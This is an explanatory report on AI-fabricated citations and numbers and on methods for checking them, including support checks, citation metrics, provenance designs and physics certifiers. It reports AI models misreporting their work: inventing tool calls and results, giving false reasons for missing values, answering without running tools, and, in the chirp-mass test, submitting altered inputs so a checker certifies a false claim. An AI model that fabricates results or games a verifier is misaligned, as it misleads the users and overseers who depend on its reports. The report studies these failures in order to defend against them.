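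Another filter uses only the reference's text. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Given one real and one invented reference from a model left out of its training data, the classifier ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time on average. For references from Kimi K2.5, the figure was 67%. "Et al." appeared in 22% of the verified references but only 5% of the others, which also had fewer authors on average.

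Such a classifier can help decide which references to look up first, but it can't establish that a paper exists. It will tend to flag real papers with one author and a plain title as suspect. Its training labels also came from the stricter threshold, so it has partly learned to recognise real references with missing or garbled details.

### Looking up court cases

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of the decisions concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The database can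 include only fabrications that someone noticed and a court ruled on.

A court case is usually easier to look up than a paper because a typical US citation gives the volume and name of a published series and the page where the decision begins. Hicks describes Citation Lookup, a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that opens a case when a user enters its citation. Developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations and flag any in the brief that it can't find.

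A flagged case may be real but missing from the collection. An invented case can also have the same citation as a real one, so the user has to compare the names of the parties. The lookup doesn't check whether the case supports the lawyer's point or whether a later court has overturned it.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a tool that automates more of this work. It extracts the case citations from a document, checks that each case exists and then checks whether the case supports the text. Its developers tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The university calls the tool accurate but gives no accuracy figure, so we can't yet compare its accuracy with that of a manual lookup.

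Penalties for false citations vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions in a Delaware case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

### New rules at conferences and arXiv

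Invented references have risen sharply at computer science conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined three conferences on language technology and found 275 papers with such references in 2025, up from 20 in 2024. Organisers have responded with automatic checks and penalties, but their standards of proof differ.

The programme chairs of ACL 2026, one of these conferences, rejected more than 100 previously accepted papers. Software flagged suspicious references, and experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

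EMNLP, another of the three, has a broader rule. It may reject a paper with any "unverifiable" reference, and the paper's authors may be unable to submit to the 2026 and 2027 conferences. The software company GPTZero checks every reference for the conference and says senior committee members will review whatever its detector flags. A real thesis or technical report could be hard to verify, so EMNLP's rule puts honest authors at more risk than ACL's did.

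ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also rejects papers with hallucinated references. Kim and colleagues note that ICLR reported a significant rate of false alarms from its automatic checker, and that conferences have not agreed on what counts as a hallucinated reference. Some people would include a real paper cited with the wrong venue, and including such cases or not changes which checker ranks best.

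arXiv suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the standard is "incontrovertible evidence", which can include a citation to a nonexistent paper. After the suspension, arXiv may accept only work that has passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. Research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), warned that it may be impossible to police at scale.

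A failed search is too little evidence for a penalty this serious. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, used a stricter test. A second reviewer looked for each doubtful work in databases, on publishers' pages and on the open web. The audit called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and the reference contained demonstrably false details. A reference with missing authors or no venue did not count as hallucinated if a reader could still identify the work.

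### When an index lists an invented work

An invented reference, unlike an invented package name, can enter an index without anyone intending it. Some scholarly search engines create entries for works they have found only in papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that other papers cite but nobody can trace to a real publication. The rate has climbed steeply since 2024.

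These entries weaken the check. In step 6 of Zhao and colleagues' procedure, a reference passes if Google Scholar has consistent evidence that several papers cite a work with that title. A fabricated reference would therefore pass if enough authors copied it, and the audit would undercount fabrications.

Journals rarely correct fabricated references, which gives them time to spread. Topaz found that 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted when his team checked. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a paper from November 2025 that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. A year later, the journal had not updated the paper. False author records may be accumulating too. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de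 IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to people who apparently don't exist.

No one yet knows how often later authors copy an invented reference. İlter suggests tracing chimeric references, because their unusual combinations of title, authors and identifier would make copies easy to recognise.

A checker can reduce the risk by ignoring entries based only on citations and requiring a DOI record that matches the title and authors, a publisher's page, or the work itself. This would reject some real but obscure works and would not catch deliberately planted papers such as the bixonimania preprints, which did exist. For the weather service, the safest approach is to make the agent supply a copy of the paper, which an engineer needs anyway to check whether it contains the six-hour rule.

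## Checking that a source supports a claim

If the weather service's agent replaces its invented citation with a real paper and supplies a copy, an engineer still has to find out whether the paper contains the six-hour rule. A *support check* compares a claim with the text cited for it. A person or program has to interpret that text, so the result is less certain than a lookup's.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

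Most systems that cite sources use *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which software finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. A typical system works like this:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages, often of about 100 tokens each.
2. It builds an index of the passages. Some indexes record which words each passage contains. Others store an *embedding* of each passage, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
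3. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index and ranks the passages by how well they match.
4. It adds the best few passages to the model's context, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them by number.
5. The model writes the answer, including the citation numbers, one token at a time.

Retrieval can supply facts that the training data lacked, but step 5 doesn't compare the answer with the passages. The passages make some continuations more probable, but what the model learned in training still affects the output. The model also predicts citation numbers the same way it predicts any other token. The search may return passages that share words with the question but don't answer it, and splitting a document into passages can separate a finding from the sentence that limits it.

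Letting a model retrieve more documents can make its citations less reliable. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had two models research questions on the web with different limits on tool calls. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% led to pages on the right topic.

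Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models had too much information to combine accurately. The scoring may explain part of the fall, because it compares each claim with each cited page separately. A sentence that takes one fact from each of two pages fails both comparisons, even if the pages together support all of it. Longer research probably produces more of these sentences.

### The steps of a support check

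A support check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Find the passage cited for each claim.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent about it.
4. Accept the supported claims, and repair or withhold the rest.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives an example of a real source that supports only part of a claim. Someone asked an AI search engine about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. One sentence of the answer stated that Webb had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet that orbits another star) and had photographed the Pillars of Creation, a region where stars form. The sentence cited a NASA page and a CNN page.

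The sentence makes two claims, one about the exoplanet and one about the Pillars. The CNN page describes Webb's image of the Pillars, so it supports the second claim. The NASA page reports only that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. Astronomers can confirm that a planet exists without photographing it, and they may already have done with other telescopes what Webb did for the first time. The NASA page therefore neither supports nor contradicts the first claim, even though it is genuine, on the right subject and headed with the words "First Exoplanet". Writing that Webb has confirmed its first exoplanet would correct the claim.

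If a source contradicts a claim, the claim may well be false. But a claim that the source doesn't address may still be true, so the system can look for a better source before withholding it.

Researchers developed this method in the early 2020s. Rashkin and colleagues gave human judges a common rule, which was to ask whether a hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang applied this test to commercial search engines. The same year, a method called FActScore split machine-written biographies into short facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. *Check your facts and try again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) added a repair loop, in which software scores a draft and prompts the model to revise it.

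### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang defined the two standard measures. *Citation recall* is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement.

Recall covers every statement about the outside world, however obvious, and a statement with no citation counts as unsupported. A citation counts towards precision if it fully supports its statement. A citation that supports only part of the statement also counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. This rule avoids penalising an answer for combining sources.

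Suppose the weather service's agent writes four sentences about filling gaps with a straight line, citing papers A, B and C.

| Sentence | What the citations support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many stations fill gaps with a straight line. | A: all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The method is accurate for gaps of up to six hours. | A: nothing; B: only up to three hours | No | 0 of 2 |
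| Its errors are largest at sunrise and in summer. | B: sunrise; C: summer | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| For longer gaps, a nearby station's readings work better. | No citation | No | None given |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. An agent could raise its precision to 100% by deleting both citations from the second sentence, and recall would stay at 50%. It could also attach every paper to every sentence, which might raise recall but would usually lower precision. Researchers therefore normally report both.

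Other researchers use the same names for different calculations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a citation as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. By that rule, paper B counts for the second sentence as well, and precision rises to 4/5, or 80%, although the sentence gives a limit twice as high as the paper's.

### Measurements of search assistants

In a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, human judges assessed the answers of four AI search engines to 1,450 queries each. On average, 51.5% of statements were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (citation precision). Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suggest that engines which copy closely from web pages cite them more accurately but also copy material that doesn't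 answer the question.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of AI assistants' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions, then rated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

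These percentages cover answers whose sources didn't support them, answers that gave no source, and answers that described their sources wrongly, so they are not measures of citation recall or precision. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users include. When the EBU compared only the BBC's results with those from an earlier BBC study, the share of answers with any kind of significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%, a sign of progress.

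### Measurements of deep-research agents

*Deep-research agents* run many searches and write long reports with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep-research agents on 130 questions. The table shows results for six of these models.

| Model | Links that worked | Links on the right topic | Claims the source supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
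| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page contains the claim. The exact percentages in the last column are less certain, because such agents score much higher on other tests. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which supplied some of the same questions, measures citation accuracy in its own way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports scores on that measure ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Those systems were older, so the lower scores in 2026 probably reflect stricter scoring more than worse models. On a third benchmark, DRACO, which has 100 tasks drawn from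 real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where errors enter three open-source systems. In these systems, some agents summarise search results, others write notes from the summaries, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. The researchers checked each agent's sentences only against the material that agent had received. A sentence could fail because the material didn't support it or because the agent had lost a citation.

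Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. Agents that wrote notes made mistakes in 46.6% to 70.8% of sentences, depending on the system.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation faults. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the sources instead of notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points. Most of the problem remained, but the result suggests that a system should pass the original text along so that no agent has to rely on the previous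 agent's summary.

### Measurements of legal and medical tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested legal research tools on more than 200 questions registered in advance. Human reviewers counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Both products search real legal documents, but this did not prevent these errors.

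The companies have had more than two years to improve these tools, so the figures may be out of date. But this type of error persists. In November 2026, Hicks wrote that one mistake lawyers should expect from AI is citing a real case for a point the case doesn't make, and recommended reading each case carefully to catch such errors.

In medicine, SourceCheckup tested whether cited sources supported the statements in chatbots' answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the test found that valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model used retrieval. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* addresses this problem by checking and correcting an answer fact by fact. The cardiology pipeline described earlier works in a similar way.

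### How reliable the judge is

Most readers probably don't check citations themselves. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Expert reviewers are too slow to check millions of answers, so automated support checks usually use a language model as the judge.

To test their judge, GPT-5 mini, Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two people labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the people for 76% of the sentences. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's κ corrects for:

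κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judge's κ with the final labels was 0.62, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. The κ between the two trained people was only somewhat higher, at 0.71.

With only fifty sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The task was also harder than just deciding whether a source supports a claim, because it had six possible labels, including separate ones for missing and incomplete citations. The judge might agree with people more often on the simpler question.

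Onweller and colleagues cite a similar earlier result. On AttributionBench, a 2024 benchmark, a version of GPT-3.5 trained to decide whether a source supports a claim scored only about 80%. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their own judge by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. They also warn that language models used as judges can favour their own writing, longer texts, or texts in a particular position.

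A judge may also rely on knowledge from its training and mark a true claim as supported when the cited passage doesn't address it. Requiring the judge to quote the supporting words makes this mistake easier to catch.

### How the splitting of claims changes the score

An answer can pass or fail depending on how finely the check divides it. Liu, Zhang and Liang treated each sentence as one statement. Under that rule, the sentence about the Webb telescope is unsupported and its citation recall is 0%. If the check splits the sentence into two claims, the one about the Pillars of Creation is supported and recall is 50%.

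The gap between the share of claims that are supported and the share of answers that are fully supported grows with answer length. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A sentence with three claims then has a 73% chance of being fully supported, and an answer with ten such sentences has a chance of about 4%. A company could therefore accurately report that sources support 90% of its system's claims, even though about 96% of the system's answers contain something unsupported.

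Fine splitting can separate a claim from context it needs. The agent's second sentence, "The method is accurate for gaps of up to six hours", makes sense alone only if the splitter replaces "the method" with "filling a gap with a straight line". If the sentence had begun with "On cloudy days", a careless split could have dropped that condition and produced a claim the agent never made.

Trivial claims can also distort the score. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know. If all five citations were correct, precision would be 100%.

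Researchers also have to decide which sentences a citation covers. In Liu, Zhang and Liang's study, a citation applied only to the sentence that contained it. The software that Onweller and colleagues built also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. The same uncited sentence might therefore pass one check and fail the other.

### Matching quotations exactly

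When an answer quotes its source, ordinary code can search the source for the quoted words, which gives the same result every time and needs no judge. This check would have caught an error reported in the EBU study, where Gemini misquoted a Radio France segment. The transcript has "c'était pas" (it wasn't), but Gemini wrote "ce n'est pas" (it isn't) and added "non, non" at the end. The answer also linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of its information, so searching the linked source would not have found the quote either.

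Code that checks quotations against a source has to ignore harmless differences, such as curly versus straight quotation marks or a word split across two lines of a PDF. Otherwise it will reject genuine quotations. It can't check paraphrases, which make up most of a typical answer.

An exact quotation can also mislead. If a paper says, "No study has shown that a straight line is accurate for six hours," an agent could quote the last eight words exactly and reverse the meaning. Hirsch and colleagues looked for less extreme versions of this problem by testing whether a whole document supported the extracts agents took from it. Of the sampled extracts, 3.8% in AI-Q and 6.4% in another system, MS-Agent, failed because they had lost important context.

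A check can combine exact matching with a judge. In Hirsch and colleagues' method, the judge first copies every passage that supports a sentence. Code confirms that the copied words appear in the material, and the judge then decides whether the passages together support the sentence. The code catches invented quotations, but the judge can still be wrong about whether the passages are sufficient. For the six-hour rule, the weather service could require the agent to give a quotation and its page number, so that an engineer has to read only one page of the paper.

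### Citations that played no part in the answer

A source can support an answer without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped lead the model to make it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might write the answer from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees, which they call *post-rationalization*.

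Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for citations afterwards. Others cite sources as they write, but the citation may still be an afterthought. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one trial, they gave the model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

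The citation moved in this way for 145 of 1,123 cited sentences (12.9%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan describe the rate as roughly one in seven, which fits two of the three sets. On questions based on other web pages, the citation moved for only 2.9% of cited sentences.

Wallat and colleagues had reported much higher rates for a larger model, Command R+. The rate was 57% when they added words to a relevant passage that the model had not cited, and 55% when they added them to a passage it had cited for something else. They counted only the answers in which the original statement reappeared, which probably raised both figures. The 55% may also include citations that would have appeared anyway. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated the second version of the test and counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time, down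 from 100% without the added words.

Training a model to give correct answers did not solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was measurably better than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the agents couldn't run their own searches as they had in training.

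These tests show that a few copied words can move a citation, but they don't measure what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalized. A citation may move even though it was faithful before the researchers altered the passages, or stay even though the cited passage never influenced the answer. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage contains some of the claim's words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

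If the paper does contain the six-hour rule, the engineer can use it as evidence regardless of how the agent came to cite it. Post-rationalization matters more when someone treats the citations as a record of how the agent reached its conclusion. An agent that settled on six hours first might have passed over several papers that recommend three. Its citation would still be correct and would pass a support check.

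The engineer could test for this by changing "six" to "three" in the copy of the paper and asking again. If the agent still answers "six" and cites the paper, its answer did not come from the paper. A system can also make the model more likely to rely on the sources by selecting passages first and showing it only those when it writes, though the model could still draw on its memory. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three approaches to answering questions about hospital records, including this one.

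### When the source is false, outdated or planted

A support check compares two texts, so it will accept a false claim if the source makes the same claim. Euronews documented an example in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) and *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (September 2026). The second article reported that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, had found chatbots passing on material from several sanctioned Russian outlets. If a chatbot repeats a false story and links to the article that contains it, the citation is correct, and both recall and precision are 100%.

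A more accurate judge would not help, because the article does support the claim. The system needs a different reference record, such as a list of publishers it should not cite. A list of sanctioned outlets is easy to apply but would miss the same story on an unlisted website. It would also have missed the preprints about bixonimania, an invented eye disease, because their authors were not known propagandists.

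A source can be unsuitable even if it isn't meant to deceive. The Radio France segment that Gemini misquoted was satire, and Gemini presented its jokes as fact when answering a serious question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore separates whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For a medical claim, adequacy depends on the study's design, its date, the patients it included, and the institution behind it.

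Other sources were accurate when written but are now out of date. An early report of a disaster, for example, can fully support a death toll that is far too low a week later. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The study suggests that assistants do worse on fast-changing stories.

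Lawyers use a *citator* to check whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. They still need it because, according to research that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside. Scientists have only a partial equivalent in retraction notices, which often come late or not at all.

A second source helps if it is independent of the first. Three news sites that rewrote one press release provide no more evidence than the press release. Tracing a claim to its origin can be difficult. In the answer about Musk, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for one claim. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a Le Monde article that only subscribers could read.

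Testing the six-hour rule on the weather service's own data would be better than finding another paper. The service has years of complete temperature records, so the engineer can delete six-hour stretches, fill each gap with a straight line, and compare the result with the deleted readings. This tests the rule at the stations where the service will use it. A paper based on coastal stations, where temperatures change slowly, might accurately support the rule, but the rule could still fail at a station in the mountains.

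## Taking values from tools and databases instead of the model

Suppose the engineer tests the six-hour rule on the weather service's own records, and a program calculates an average error of 0.42 degrees. The agent could still write 0.24 in its report. A support check might catch the mistake afterwards, but a stricter design prevents it by having software, not the model, insert the number.

### Keeping the model from writing the value

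*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes an early version of this design. The model receives structured data and writes text with references to fields, such as `visitor.city`. A program then replaces each reference with the field's value, such as Portland. The weather service's agent would write `test.mean_error`, and the program would insert 0.42. The agent could still choose the wrong field, but it couldn't garble or invent the value.

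The software can also attach each value's *provenance*, a record of where it came from. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers who make light sensors. Each answer lists the tool called, the inputs sent and the values returned, so an engineer can repeat the call. *TRACER* (2026) extends the idea to sentences, each of which needs a passage copied exactly from a tool's output and a label such as "quotation" or "inference".

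A check on finished text has to find each number, work out what it refers to and look it up. Any number it misses reaches the reader unchecked. Under the stricter design, in which tools supply the values, a number that no tool returned can't appear, as long as the software also stops the model from writing its own numbers.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the model writes the number but tags it with the identifier of a database record. The software that displays the answer compares the two and adds a "verified" mark if they match. Suppose the record gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. "6%" passes if the rules allow rounding to a whole number, but fails if they require an exact match. An untagged "5.7%" gets no mark, even though it is correct. The model can't forge the mark, but the scheme helps little if the model leaves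 most of its numbers untagged.

### Invented values and missing values

*PEN-STACK* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) applies the stricter design to genome writing, the insertion of whole genes into a genome. A plan must specify where the gene goes, which enzyme inserts it and how to deliver it to the cell. The system has 22 tools for these decisions. Each result includes its provenance and the conditions that the tool covers, and the software locks the result against ordinary changes. If a request falls outside those conditions, the tool returns "unknown".

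The researchers gave three models 40 planning goals. Each goal required six quantities that only a tool could calculate, such as the expected number of insertions in the wrong place. When a model had no tools, any quantity it stated as fact counted as invented. When it had tools, a program compared every number in its plan with the result of calling the tool directly. The last column of the table shows the share of quantities for which the model obtained a tool's answer, counting "unknown" as an answer.

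| Model | Invented, no tools | Invented, no tools but told not to invent | Invented, with tools | Resolved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super (120 billion parameters) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27.1% |

The tools could supply numbers for at most four of the six quantities. Nemotron obtained all four for 34 of the 40 goals, and Qwen for only one.

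When told not to invent anything, two of the models also stopped inventing values, but they supplied none of the 240 quantities. A system can therefore avoid inventing values without being useful, so an evaluation should report both the share of stated values that lack a source and the share of required values that the system supplied.

In 7 of the 120 runs with tools, the model called no tool and answered in prose, which passed the check because it contained no numbers. The lock on results works only inside the running program, so other software can alter the results after they leave it. The system also drops any constraint with a misspelled field name without warning, and can then approve a design that breaks that constraint.

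A value from a tool or database can still be inaccurate. One tool predicts how active an inserted gene will be. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with measurements when it used the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.16 when it used its default data. In the default case, the system still returns the prediction but labels it as unvalidated.

More capable models also invent values when they have no tools. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to choose laser settings for printing metal parts. Across 725 runs with tools, the model faithfully reported the predictions that the researchers scored. Without tools, it made up tool calls or results in 80% of runs.

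### When a tool fails or the number describes something else

A model that writes its own answer from tool results has to recognise when a tool has returned nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable results for 688 questions. In 14.1% of its responses, the model stated a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, and 45.3% when the tool reported "ok" but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

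Adding one sentence to the prompt cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The sentence required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered. Tools can help by reporting failures clearly. For example, the server that Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani built returns an error for any metal it doesn't cover.

The harness can also let a model answer before the tool runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines 469 wrong answers that commercial models gave without completing a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool. Making the model stop after each request would prevent this.

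A number copied correctly from a real document can still be the wrong answer. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. It answered 256, a number from an official filing, but that was the number held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

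Zhu and colleagues therefore checked separately whether a number matched its source and whether it referred to the right organisation, quantity, period, unit and scope. On questions about group totals, the hardest type, about 91% of the numbers passed the first check but fewer than half passed the second. These questions covered only nine groups. Across all questions, between 5.3% and 14.9% of each agent's numbers passed the first check and failed the second. A provenance record for the weather service should likewise include the station, date and unit of each temperature.

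### Checking chemical claims against databases

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, let the model write freely and retrieve a value only when a check fails:

1. Software extracts checkable claims from the answer, such as a compound's formula.
2. It tests each claim by the cheapest method that can settle it, starting with the rules for writing formulas and moving on to databases such as PubChem.
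3. If a claim fails, the software gives the model the reference value and asks for a corrected answer.

In a test with 528 prompts, this reduced the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%. It needed less than a third as many retrievals as supplying reference data with every prompt would have. Most of the improvement came from the two models that made the most errors.

| Model | Wrong formulas before | Wrong formulas after |
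|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

A formula relates the error rate afterwards, *e*₁, to the rate before, *e*₀:

*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*₀)*fb*

*d* is the share of errors that the software detects, and *r* is the share of detected errors that the model then repairs. In the second term, which covers harm to correct claims, *f* is the share of correct claims that the software wrongly flags, and *b* is the share of those that the model then makes wrong. For chemical formulas, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97. The first term alone gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.795), or 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

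Detection was the bottleneck because it varied far more than repair. Across types of claim, models repaired 80–97% of the errors they were told about, but the software detected only 19% to 94% of errors. Detection was lowest for formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The error rate for these claims fell only from 31% to 24%. With 19% detection, the formula's first term predicts an error rate of about 25% even with perfect repair, which differs slightly from the observed 24% because the rates are estimates. If detection rose to 82%, repairing only 80% of the detected errors would lower the error rate to about 11%.

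In an additional test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote formulas with special subscript characters that the checking software couldn't read, so the software caught almost no errors and the model's error rate stayed at 50%. Software that inserts values itself avoids this problem because it doesn't have to find them in the text.

Flagging more errors helps only if the software can also supply the right value. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that flagged formation energies when a model's repeated answers disagreed. Detection rose to at least 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector could not supply a reference value, and it also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

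A database can also supply the wrong standard, another case of the specification gap. The software flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held calculated ones that are 1–2 electronvolts too low.

Correcting the facts in an answer did not always correct its conclusion. On 52 tasks, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula, accuracy was 80% when software checked only the underlying facts and 83% without checks. When the software also calculated the final quantity from the verified facts and compared it with the model's answer, accuracy rose to 90%. One model, Qwen3-235B, accounted for nearly all of that gain.

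### Why the checker must calculate what it certifies

A model can satisfy a correct calculation without answering the question. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, built a system in which a model proposes a design and a physics program returns "certified", "impossible" or "unknown". One of their tests concerns the *chirp mass* of two orbiting bodies, a quantity that governs the gravitational waves they emit:

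*M* = (*m*₁*m*₂)^(3/5) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)^(1/5)

A pair with masses of 36 and 29 Suns has a chirp mass of 28.1. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to verify the false claim that this pair's chirp mass was 50. In one version of the system, the model submitted both the masses and the claimed chirp mass to the checker, so it could submit different masses, such as 57.4 and 57.4, which do give 50. The checker would then confirm the arithmetic and certify the wrong pair. This version issued false certificates in 10 of 15 trials.

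In the other version, the checker took the masses from the question, did not let the model change them, and calculated the chirp mass itself. It issued no false certificates in 80 trials across two models and five fields of science and engineering. The 15 trials above used the kind of question most vulnerable to this trick. On 25 impossible goals from all five fields, the first version issued two false certificates for Gemini and one for Llama 3.3 70B.

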